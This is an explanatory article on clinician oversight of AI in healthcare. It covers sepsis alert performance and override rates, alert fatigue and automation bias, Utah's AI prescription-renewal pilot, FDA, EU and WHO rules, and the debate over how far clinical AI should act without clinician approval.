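# Clinician Oversight of AI-Supported Care

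## What clinician oversight of AI involves

In clinician oversight of AI, a doctor, nurse or other health professional checks what an AI system produces for a patient's care. Many of these systems are clinical decision support software, which gives clinicians alerts, predictions or recommendations about a particular patient. Others write up visits, draft replies to patients or prepare orders for clinicians to sign. An output is anything such a system gives a clinician to act on.

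The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) describes a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer, in which clinicians judge a diagnosis or message that they would once have produced themselves. The agency warns that this arrangement depends on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they do not always do. *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* (Yang, Liu and Liu, 2026) names three responses open to the reviewer, who can accept an output and act on it as given, modify it before acting on it, or override it by rejecting it.

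### A sepsis warning from start to finish

Sepsis is a whole-body inflammatory response that damages the organs and is a leading cause of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that looks for it. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University built one such system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS). *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes its use at a 285-bed community hospital. The software estimates each patient's risk in real time from the electronic record. It issues an alert only when the record also shows a sign of organ dysfunction, because clinicians wanted warnings they could verify at the bedside. The physician then opens a page that lists the measurements behind the alert, with the most important starred. From there, the physician confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or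 pauses it until more information comes in.

Suppose an AI system issues a sepsis alert for a patient whose blood pressure has dropped the day after surgery. A physician who accepts the alert examines the patient, confirms sepsis, and orders blood cultures and antibiotics. A physician who modifies it agrees that the patient has sepsis but changes the usual treatment, perhaps giving less fluid because the patient has heart failure. A physician who overrides it finds that blood loss explains the readings and dismisses the alert.

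A fourth option is to defer the decision. *SimClinician* (Cenacchi, Cao and Richards, 2025), a simulation platform for mental-health diagnosis, logs deferrals separately from acceptances and overrides, and distinguishes overrides that raise the AI's severity rating from those that lower it. Both distinctions are worth recording in a real hospital. Tracking deferrals matters because a deferred decision that nobody returns to has the same effect as a dismissal.

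Over two years at five hospitals, TREWS generated 31,591 alerts from 469,419 patient encounters. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, 73% of them within three hours, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. So most evaluated alerts did not end in a confirmation, even though the 20 clinicians whom Henry and colleagues interviewed in 2018 and 2019 all preferred TREWS to the alert it replaced. (One member of the research team has an affiliation with Bayesian Health, the company that sells the system.)

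Other hospitals deliver predictions differently, which affects how clinicians reject them. The review *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) found that pop-ups, which clinicians must acknowledge before continuing, were the most common form of alert. Hospitals also show scores on dashboards, compile worklists of high-risk patients, attach ready-made sets of orders to a score, or page a response team. A clinician who disregards a score on a dashboard may leave no record of rejecting it.

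### Following and rejecting, rightly and wrongly

Whether a response was a good one depends on whether the output was right, which gives four combinations.

| | AI output is right | AI output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician follows it** | The patient benefits from the output | The clinician acts on an error |
| **Clinician rejects it** | The patient loses the benefit | The clinician stops an error |

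A modified output can fall into two cells at once, because the clinician follows one part of it and rejects another.

Hospitals often track the override rate, the share of alerts or recommendations that clinicians reject or dismiss. This rate can mislead because it combines rejections of correct advice, which are failures, with rejections of incorrect advice, which are successes. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of a sepsis model from Epic, a maker of electronic health records, on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. By Epic's count, 731 hospitals were using it in August 2025. When the alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, so a high override rate could consist mostly of correct rejections.

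The lowest of those figures comes from the University of Michigan. The results there imply that, in 10,000 encounters, about 410 patients develop sepsis and the model flags 246 of them in advance. It also flags about 1,630 patients who do not develop sepsis. A physician who judged every flag correctly would therefore override 1,630 of the 1,876 flags, or 87%. A physician who dismissed 87% of flags at random would have the same override rate but would dismiss about 214 of the 246 correct warnings. A physician who accepted every flag would have a 100% acceptance rate and would treat about 1,630 people for a condition they do not have.

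The table leaves out cases in which the software produces no output. In the Michigan example, 164 patients with sepsis never trigger a flag, so a clinician who waits for alerts has nothing to override. Wong and colleagues also had to exclude 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because those patients met the criteria within an hour of evaluation and before a blood count was available. The model gives no reliable prediction that early.

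The apparent size of the override problem depends on how a hospital counts warnings. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) found that 14.5% of warnings from the same Epic model were correct when they counted each patient once, and 4% when they counted every prediction separately. A hospital that logs each repeated alert will report a higher override rate than one that logs patients, even if clinicians at both behave the same way.

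Clinicians' responses to an alert can also affect whether it is counted as correct. Wong and colleagues used a standard definition of sepsis that requires both organ dysfunction and suspected infection, and they inferred suspicion from clinicians' orders for cultures and antibiotics. A physician who starts treatment because of a false alert can therefore help make it count as correct in the data. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's measured accuracy.

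### Alert fatigue and automation bias

Alert fatigue occurs when clinicians receive so many alerts, or so many irrelevant ones, that they pay less attention even to important alerts and ignore useful outputs. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output even when other available evidence shows it is wrong.

Ignoring a correct alert can harm patients. The review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) cites a five-hospital study of TREWS, a sepsis alert system, in which 6,877 patients met the criteria for sepsis. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The study did not randomise clinicians' responses, so some of that difference may reflect which patients got a quick response. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one major health system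 acknowledged only 13% of their Epic sepsis alerts in 2023.

According to AHRQ, automation bias grows under time pressure and heavy workload. The agency also describes a related problem, automation complacency, in which people monitor a system poorly because it is usually reliable. One clinician who used TREWS told Henry and colleagues that many people "will quickly default to having a tool tell them what to do", and reported having seen it happen.

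Reducing either alert fatigue or complacency can make the other worse. A hospital that raises its alert threshold will relieve some fatigue, but the remaining alerts will more often be right, and complacency develops when alerts are usually right. Telling clinicians to be more sceptical may lead them to reject more good outputs along with the bad. A general change in trust therefore mostly replaces one kind of error with the other. Clinicians make fewer errors of both kinds only if they get better at telling right outputs from wrong ones.

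Neither term covers every mistake in its cell. Following a wrong alert is not automation bias if the physician had no evidence against it, and rejecting a correct alert after careful thought is not alert fatigue. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, also distinguish decision-support alerts from bedside monitor alarms. A monitor alarm comes from a device measuring the patient or detecting a sensor fault, and it calls for a different response, so findings about one do not necessarily apply to the other.

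### What the reviewer has to check

The alert that TREWS replaced appeared whenever a patient met at least two criteria for systemic inflammation, such as fever or a fast heart rate, plus one for organ dysfunction. A reviewer can check a simple rule like this by hand, confirming that the readings are correct and asking whether something else explains them. The alert was easy to check, but it worked poorly. One physician complained of constant prompts to repeat a blood test even after ruling out sepsis, and at other hospitals fewer than 20% of patients flagged by similar criteria had the condition.

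A predictive score combines many measurements using weights that a computer has learned from past patients, and clinicians cannot retrace the calculation at the bedside. Most of the TREWS users could not explain how it differed from a rule, and some wrongly believed that it checked readings against fixed limits. They were not troubled by this because they relied on examining the patient, but an examination does not show how reliable the score is. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* (2026) sets out the minimum a clinician should understand: that false alarms are unavoidable, that raising the alert threshold reduces them but misses more cases, and that a score can rank patients correctly without being well calibrated. A score is well calibrated if, among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% turn out to have the condition. Clinicians also need to know how a score performs at their own hospital.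 The Epic score threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare, so a score of 30 would have set off an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

Generative systems, which compose text, give the reviewer much more to do. A single note or treatment plan can contain dozens of statements, any of which may be false, and can also omit something important. The reviewer has to check it against the patient, the record or the original conversation.

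In a Utah pilot, the company Doctronic uses generative AI to interview patients and renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The reviewing physician can authorise a renewal, ask for more information or refuse it, and can also approve one that the system declined. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Where the first physician wanted more information, a second looked at the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of them found the renewal appropriate. But the physicians were relying on information that the AI had gathered. A physician who reads only the AI's interview cannot know about a new symptom if the system never asked about it.

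### Approving each output or monitoring a process

The Utah pilot also moves in stages from one kind of oversight to another, under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the prescription goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards. From then on, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Throughout, the system refers complex or conflicting cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can also request a physician's review.

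During the first stage, a physician can stop a wrong renewal. Once review happens after the renewal, the patient may already have taken the drug, and the physician can only limit the damage and correct later decisions. Reviewing only a sample further weakens the check on individual cases. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and got ten wrong, a sample of 5% to 10% would include, on average, at most one of the ten. Such a sample can reveal a system that fails often, but each patient's safety depends mainly on the referral rules, and so partly on the AI's ability to recognise a case it should not handle.

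After seven months, the pilot was still in its first stage. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, records no serious safety incidents, but the state's medical licensing board called in April for the programme's immediate suspension. *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026) reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review.

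Yang and colleagues expect clinicians more generally to move into this kind of supervisory role, monitoring and correcting processes that AI runs. They point out that existing rules do not define how much review remains meaningful as systems become more autonomous. A workable definition of meaningful oversight is review by someone with the information, time, skill and authority to change the result, all of which are necessary. A Utah pharmacist can send any AI renewal to a physician, but that authority is of little use if the pharmacist does not know what the patient told the system or has forty other prescriptions waiting. A law that requires human sign-off can give a reviewer authority without providing the information, time or skill.

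### Two tests of success

Oversight could count as successful if the clinician and the AI together do better than the AI alone, meaning that the clinician's review adds something. A less demanding standard, at least where the AI is strong, is that introducing the AI does not make care worse than it would be with the clinician working unaided.

Suppose, for illustration, that clinicians alone get 80 cases in 100 right, the AI alone gets 90, and clinicians reviewing the AI's output get 86. Care has improved, but the reviewers have removed more correct answers than they have added. If the AI alone gets only 70 right and clinicians reviewing its output get 77, the reviewers have improved on the AI, but patients would have been better off with clinicians alone. As AI systems improve, it becomes easier for reviewers using AI to outperform clinicians alone and harder for them to outperform the AI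 alone. Both comparisons also depend on what is counted, since a reviewer who introduces several trivial errors while preventing one fatal overdose has lowered the average accuracy but probably helped patients.

Either test requires a separate measure of how often the outcome was right, which agreement between physician and AI cannot provide. Doctronic's proposal to the state cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's 81% of the time. Experts who reviewed the mismatches judged that the AI performed better in 36.1% of them.

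## Four views on how far clinician review can be relied on

Doctors' organisations, regulators and researchers disagree about how much a clinician's approval protects patients. Some treat it as the main safeguard. Others expect clinicians to become supervisors of AI's work and want them to train and qualify for that job. A third group would rely mainly on hospitals and developers to keep patients safe, because they can monitor thousands of cases at once. A fourth would let AI act without a clinician approving each case wherever it outperforms clinicians. Some of the people named below hold parts of more than one view.

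### Keeping the clinician's approval as the main safeguard

John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), says in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) that "as it is today, physicians have to be in the loop." The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to stress that AI should assist a physician's judgement. The American College of Physicians, which represents internal medicine specialists, also holds that AI should complement physicians' decisions, not replace them, according to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026).

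One argument for this position is that clinicians know things about the patient that the software does not. A physician at the bedside can see that a patient is bleeding, or learn that she would rather go home than have another operation. Rattan (2025), in *Are humans the weakest link in clinical safety?*, adds that AI systems remain fragile, opaque and vulnerable to bias in their training data. Rattan advises Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes. He argues that AI cannot fully understand a patient's values and preferences, and that clinicians cannot hand over the conversations in which they explain uncertain outcomes and obtain consent.

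Accountability is a separate argument for clinician review, and it would hold even if the software knew everything the clinician knows. When a clinician signs off a decision, the patient has a named person who must explain it and can lose a licence over it. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, conclude from a review of the field that clinical AI should leave clinicians accountable and give them outputs they can contest. They also cite an evaluation in which experienced endoscopists classified bowel polyps slightly more accurately than the software.

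Whyte appeals to patients' preferences by asking whether anyone with chest pain would really choose to have a language model treat them in an emergency department. Many people would surely say no, but his question doesn't show how many, and the same people might answer differently about renewing a blood-pressure prescription. The AMA also represents physicians, whose role is at stake.

Rattan himself doubts that the case for sign-off will last. He points out that diagnostic error is already a leading cause of harm, and that clinicians get tired, hurried and attached to their first idea. If AI keeps improving, clinicians could end up introducing errors into an otherwise reliable process. He thinks medicine has not reached that point, but he wants rules that can change when it does.

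### What the WHO, the FDA and the EU ask for

The World Health Organization (WHO) lists protecting human autonomy among the six principles in its guidance on AI for health, meaning that humans should remain in control of health-care systems and medical decisions (wording reproduced by the Asian Development Bank). Control could mean deciding whether to use AI for a particular decision, or varying how much discretion people keep, according to a passage quoted in Diplomatic Courier. A hospital could do both without having a clinician approve every output. The WHO's later guidance on large multimodal models, which handle text, images and other kinds of data, lists automation bias and the loss of physicians' skills as risks, as the law firm Baker McKenzie (2024) reports. None of this guidance binds hospitals by itself.

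In the United States, a clinician's ability to review software helps to determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it at all. A 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts decision support from regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

- The software does not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
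- It works from medical information, such as test results, a patient's history or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's decision and does not replace or direct that person's judgement.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

To meet the last criterion, the FDA recommends that developers state which patients the software is for and what information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, and the output should show when patient data are missing or unexpected. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions does not qualify, because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules on a tool that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking,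 blood pressure and a blood test. If the same tool predicted an event in the next 24 hours, the rules would apply. By that reasoning, a sepsis alert would also be a regulated device.

The FDA issued the current version of its guidance on 29 January 2026, replacing one from 6 January. The 2022 guidance required software to offer more than one option, but the FDA now tolerates a single recommendation where only one is clinically appropriate. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes this as a significant departure. It leaves the reviewer with no listed alternative for comparison. Cooley, a law firm that advises software developers, also criticises the FDA for supporting its concern about automation bias with only a 2004 aerospace paper. The current version still cites only that paper on the point.

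The exemption reduces the regulator's review of software on the grounds that clinicians can check it themselves. But the criterion depends on what the developer intended and disclosed, so software can meet it even if clinicians never open the explanation.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as it appears on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, puts the first duty on developers, who must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The article also explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and where it is used.

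For medical AI, Article 14 requires the ability to intervene, but it does not require a clinician to approve each output. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places, where two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. An AI device counts as high-risk if device law requires an outside body to assess it, and the law firm Taylor Wessing estimates that this covers the vast majority of AI devices. Cooley reports that the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the high-risk rules from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices, and from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses listed in the Act's Annex III. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the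 EU AI Act* gives the same new dates.

The content of the AI Act's duties for medical devices could change, as well as their date. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, campaigned unsuccessfully for device law to be the only route for AI requirements. But the Commission gained the power to limit AI Act duties that duplicate device law. In December 2025 it had also proposed making device law the main framework, with the AI Act applying to medical devices only to a limited extent.

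### Training and credentialing clinicians as supervisors

Yang and colleagues expect clinicians to move into a supervisory role, but argue that the conditions for meaningful oversight may weaken as AI outputs become more numerous, complex and time-sensitive.

The number of outputs, their complexity and their urgency could each weaken review. A physician with 20 minutes has two minutes for each of ten outputs, but only 20 seconds for each of 60. A treatment plan takes longer to check than an alert, even when it is the only output to review. A warning that needs a response within minutes leaves no time to look anything up, which is why the FDA excludes time-critical software from its exemption.

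Supervision would also require skills that medical training has not emphasised, such as noticing that a system has begun to behave differently. Yang and colleagues therefore want AI oversight to become part of professional education, continuing education and clinical privileging, the process by which a hospital decides what each clinician may do there. A hospital that requires surgeons to prove their competence before performing a new operation could require the same of physicians before they supervise an AI triage system.

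They also tested the proposal against three imagined futures: one where regulation keeps pace with AI, one where it stays patchy while AI spreads, and one where a serious failure leads governments to clamp down. They judged that competence in oversight would probably be worth having in all three, but that policies assuming steady technical progress would hold up less well.

Yang and colleagues wrote a viewpoint article and did not measure clinicians' performance. They say that they consulted no expert panel and have not validated their priorities. They argue that oversight may erode, based on earlier research into alert fatigue. Whether the same thing happens with AI-written notes or prepared orders is a separate question.

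Some clinicians do expect their role to change. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, an interview study, physicians and nurses described a future in which they would move from consulting AI tools to delegating parts of a workflow to them, with people monitoring the result. One physician expected such a system to "organize the entire workflow" behind the scenes. A nurse welcomed the prospect of less organisational work but still wanted to know what the system had done. The interviewers had briefed participants on more autonomous AI beforehand.

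If review weakens because clinicians have too many outputs and too little time, certifying them will not give them more time. Skill is the only condition for meaningful oversight that training supplies. The best reply is probably that trained supervisors would focus their limited attention on the cases most likely to be wrong, and that credentialing would at least keep unprepared people out of the role. Yang and colleagues would also give hospitals and developers duties of their own.

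### Making hospitals and developers the main safeguard

Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Clinician in the loop*, a BMJ analysis, that clinician oversight shifts responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. The article begins with an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the AI's output could lead to an unnecessary and possibly harmful procedure. Doctors who override it have to reassure the patient and document why they didn't take a biopsy, and if the AI turns out to be right, the patient has lost time and the doctor may be liable for the delay.

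In that example the endocrinologist carries the risk of either choice, although the developer built the tool and knows far more about how often it raises false alarms. Toro-Tobon says the arrangement rests on a fragile assumption that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can also reliably detect errors in complex systems. Regulation addresses this problem unevenly. Diagnostic AI in radiology falls under device rules, but the risk scores that many hospitals build for their emergency departments often go unregulated, as does general-purpose generative AI in primary care.

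Toro-Tobon says that the FDA, the EU and the WHO all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before use. The texts described above are less strict: they mostly call for a person to be able to review, intervene or stay in control, and leave it to hospitals to require a signature on each output. The criticism applies at least as strongly to hospitals that require this signature without giving the signer time to read the output.

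The positive case for institutions is that they see many more cases than any one clinician. Suppose an update doubles a system's error rate from 2% to 4%. A physician who sees 50 outputs a month will encounter, on average, two errors instead of one, and could easily attribute the difference to chance. A hospital that handles 20,000 outputs a month will have about 800 errors instead of 400, and can detect the increase if it checks enough cases against what actually happened. The developer can compare hospitals to find out whether the fault lies in the software or in one site's data.

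Yang and colleagues propose that before a hospital uses an AI system, it should record who is responsible for development, integration into the hospital's records, local testing, monitoring, incident review and staff training. The record should also name who has the authority to suspend the system. They give the example of a tool that drafts notes from consultations. A vendor's update may make the tool perform worse for some groups of patients, and no single physician is well placed to notice.

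Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW Leibniz Centre for European Economic Research, makes a related complaint about AI in general. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, he says too many people "perceive human oversight as a panacea" and stop worrying once somebody is there to check the results. He also notes that people are not always good judges of AI decisions, partly because they often cannot see how a model reached them.

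Monitoring in bulk, as in the later stages of the Utah pilot, finds most errors only after they have reached patients. It also needs money, data and staff, which Yang and colleagues concede large academic centres could provide more easily than community hospitals. Supporters therefore usually want to keep clinicians' review as well. They disagree with the AMA mainly over which safeguard a hospital should rely on when deciding whether a system is safe enough to use.

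### Letting AI act where it outperforms clinicians

In August 2026 the medical journal JAMA published the most prominent argument for removing the reviewer, *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* Ezekiel Emanuel, a bioethicist and former White House health adviser, wrote it with Abe Baker-Butler and Neal and Vinod Khosla. They reject the positions of the AMA and the American College of Physicians. They also reject the physician Robert Wachter's prediction that AI-aided physicians will offer the best care while AI-only care becomes medicine's "economy class".

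They argue that AI already surpasses physicians at gathering information from patients, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatments and managing some chronic diseases. They also argue that once AI alone is consistently better than people alone, a person who corrects it is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance". They base this second claim on pooled experiments that compared people, AI and the two together. They expect it to become common for reviewers to remove more correct answers than they add, as in the earlier illustration.

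They offer two mechanisms, according to Medical Economics. One is algorithm aversion, a tendency to distrust and override an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate. About three-quarters of studies on the subject found it, and it was strongest among highly trained experts. The other is the loss of skill that comes from leaving a task to AI, which would make the reviewer less useful over time. They compare medicine with chess, where a person working with a computer was the strongest player for some years, until computers alone became stronger.

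Some evidence already supports delegated treatment. The essay cites a 2023 randomised trial in which a voice-based AI adjusted insulin doses for people with type 2 diabetes. Those using the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care.

Emanuel and his co-authors predict that autonomous AI will be ready for "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. They confine the claim to cognitive tasks, because robots cannot yet perform surgery or deliver babies unaided. They acknowledge that most of the supporting evidence comes from simulated cases and that a few recent studies found that physicians did as well as or better than AI. Some of the comparisons used OpenAI's o3 and may understate what current systems can do, because much stronger models now exist. Two of the co-authors have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal Khosla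 runs Curai Health, an AI healthcare company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

Prasad, a physician who thinks the essay's central claim is entirely possible, says physicians reacted angrily. Sumant Ranji, another physician, argues in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's decades of quality improvement work give reason for caution. Getting a diagnosis right is one step in a long process, and patients benefit only if the later steps also go well. Emanuel responded to critics in general in an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive (2026), saying that refusing to accept AI's wider role delays decisions about how to use and pay for it. In its summary of the essay, epocrates notes that health insurers have no payment category for care without a clinician and that liability law still assumes a person is supervising.

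In *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare*, Jia, Evans and colleagues (2025) make the narrower proposal that AI act autonomously for a subset of patients and support clinicians in the remaining cases. The team includes computer scientists at the University of York, clinicians at two NHS trusts and an employee of Histofy, a company in Coventry.

Dividing up cases this way can help even if the AI is worse than clinicians overall. Suppose 700 of 1,000 cases are straightforward, and the AI gets 99% of these right while clinicians get 97%. On the 300 difficult cases, the AI gets 70% right and clinicians get 80%. The AI alone would get 903 cases right, and clinicians alone would get 919. If the AI handled the straightforward cases and clinicians the difficult ones, the total would be 933. The gain depends on sorting the cases correctly, and nobody checks a difficult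 case that the system has mistaken for a straightforward one.

### Five levels of autonomy

Supporters and opponents of delegation often misunderstand each other because "autonomous AI" can mean anything from renewing a prescription to running a patient's treatment for a year. Liu and Liu (2026) propose a five-level scale in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*. They also wrote the framework with Yang, so the two papers are not independent. The examples in the last column are illustrations.

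| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | The software displays a patient's kidney results over time |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | It recommends a lower dose of a drug |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | It prepares the order for the lower dose, and a physician authorises it |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | It lowers the dose itself, within limits that the hospital has set |
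| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | It manages the patient's treatment over months and adapts its approach |

A level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, so one product can have several levels. The same software might recommend a new drug at A1 and reorder a routine blood test at A3. The level depends mainly on whether the system can carry out the action and whether a person must authorise it for that patient. Liu and Liu also describe how strongly the system influences the decision, how far into the future its actions reach and whether it can change its own scope.

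The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the system starts to prepare actions that are ready to carry out, but a clinician must give explicit, informed authorisation in each case before the action is taken. At A3, this authorisation is no longer necessary. The Utah prescription pilot crosses from A2 to A3 when it moves from its first stage to its second.

A physician who signs 40 prepared orders without reading them has given explicit authorisation for each one, but not informed authorisation. The system is formally at A2, but its effects on patients are much closer to those of A3, and it lacks the limits and monitoring that a hospital would presumably want before delegating anything.

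Liu and Liu would have hospitals write an automation scope of practice for each permitted action. This document, modelled on the rules that define what a nurse or pharmacist may do, would state what the system may do and under which conditions. An autonomy safety case would set out the evidence for granting that authority at that site and the remaining risks. If the conditions were not met, the hospital would withhold the action, move it to a lower level or suspend it.

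Liu and Liu state that greater autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain appropriate for some systems. An AMA member could use the scale to argue for stopping at A2, and Emanuel could use it to argue for A3. Liu and Liu's paper is also a viewpoint, and they say that working through examples does not show that delegated action is safe.

Other writers draw the main line in a similar place. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* says that safety and accountability requirements should start to tighten at its Level 3, where software moves from advising to carrying out delegated work. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the wider field, adds that human oversight matters most before a high-consequence or irreversible action, and least when it is a nominal final check. By that test, a hospital might reasonably delegate a repeat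 blood test to software but still require a clinician to approve chemotherapy, whatever the system's average accuracy on the two.

### The questions of fact that divide the views

Part of this disagreement is about values. Someone who believes a human should answer for every medical decision may want a clinician to approve each one, even if that makes the decisions somewhat less accurate. Much of the rest of the disagreement is about facts.

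The most direct question is whether clinicians who review AI outputs correct more errors than they introduce, and whether that changes when the AI is better at the task than they are. Emanuel's argument fails if good reviewers still improve a strong system's outputs, while the AMA's position becomes much harder to defend if these reviewers usually make the outputs worse.

A second question is whether clinicians read the sixtieth output of the day as carefully as the first, and whether they notice a false sentence in a fluent note as readily as an implausible alert. If they do not, the cause could be a lack of skill, which training might fix, or a lack of time and information, which it would not. Yang and colleagues' proposal for credentials depends heavily on which of these is the cause.

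The case for relying on institutions depends on whether hospitals and developers notice a deteriorating system sooner than the clinicians who use it, and soon enough to protect patients. Those who favor delegation need to know whether the results of studies comparing AI with physicians hold for real patients, who forget symptoms and contradict themselves. Most of these studies still use simulated or written-up cases, according to a table in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026). They also need to know whether a system can tell which cases it should refer to a person.

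The remaining questions are whether clinicians who work with AI every day for years keep the skills they need to catch its mistakes, and whether fear of a lawsuit makes them more or less likely to override an output they believe is wrong.

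## Does scrutiny fall as alerts and recommendations multiply?

Hospital software interrupted clinicians with alerts long before it used modern AI, and research on alert fatigue is still the largest body of evidence on how people cope with a growing number of outputs. Most of this research covers software that uses simple rules to warn about risky drug combinations or remind clinicians of care that is due, such as a vaccination. Clinicians reject most of these alerts, and those who receive more of them tend to accept a smaller share. It is much less clear why, or how many of the rejected alerts deserved attention.

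### Two explanations for alert fatigue

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, distinguish two mechanisms of alert fatigue. One is cognitive overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have time or attention to sort, so they miss useful alerts among useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

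If overload is the cause, clinicians should accept fewer alerts when they receive many at once, when their patients are complicated and when many of the alerts are uninformative. A hospital could then help by cutting uninformative alerts or reducing clinicians' workload. If desensitisation is the cause, clinicians should accept a new alert most often soon after launch and steadily less often afterwards, even if the total number of alerts stays the same. The hospital would then do better to retire old alerts or change how they look.

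Earlier studies supported both desensitisation and overload. Embi and Leonard found in 2012 that clinicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks, as desensitisation predicts. Consistent with overload, Miller and colleagues found in 2011 that the number of less important alerts arriving at the same time was the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides of drug-interaction alerts. But an influential 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts clinicians received and the percentage they overrode.

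### A test in New York clinics

Ancker and colleagues tested both explanations on the records of 112 primary care clinicians (93 physicians and 19 nurse practitioners) at a network of clinics in and around New York City. Between January 2010 and June 2013, these clinicians received 1,266,325 reminders about recommended care and 326,203 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted about 19% of the reminders. Acceptance of the drug warnings was below 1%, too low to show much about what reduced it further.

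For each additional reminder per patient encounter, the likelihood of accepting a reminder was 30% lower. This is a relative reduction, so a clinician who sees three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them would accept 14% if a fourth were added. The number accepted would fall from 0.6 to 0.56 per visit, so the extra reminder would slightly reduce the total acted on. The median in these clinics was 3.2 reminders per encounter, so many clinicians were already near the point where this could happen.

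Clinicians were also less likely to accept reminders when more of them were repeats, which the researchers defined as the same alert shown to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. About a quarter of reminders and a third of drug warnings were repeats. Each five-point rise in the percentage of repeated reminders was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of acceptance. By that estimate, a clinician for whom 40% of reminders are repeats would be about a third less likely to accept a reminder than a clinician for whom 20% are.

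Other results complicate the idea that busier clinicians pay less attention. Neither the number of patients nor the number of encounters per year had a detectable effect on acceptance. Clinicians who received more drug warnings per encounter were more likely to accept reminders. The researchers suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many medicines. Nurse practitioners were about four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug warning, but they still accepted fewer than 1% of them.

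The null result for workload is weaker than it looks because workload was measured in patients per year. A physician who works two hectic days a week would count as having a light workload. Pressure at the moment of a decision may matter more. *Thinking versus Doing* (Handel, Heizlsperger and colleagues, 2026) used detailed emergency department logs and the near-random assignment of patients to physicians, and found that cognitive load influences how physicians allocate attention when they diagnose and treat patients.

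The New York data gave little support for desensitisation. Six reminders were new during the study and had enough data to follow over time, and only one showed an early peak followed by a drop. That was a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65, and the drop was probably because more patients later in the season said they had already had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians were also receiving more than 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have become desensitised to reminders in general before any of the six appeared.

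Overload and desensitisation are also hard to separate. Ancker and colleagues treated repeated alerts as a source of overload because they rarely tell a clinician anything new. But desensitisation is also supposed to come from seeing the same alert again, so the finding on repeats could support either explanation.

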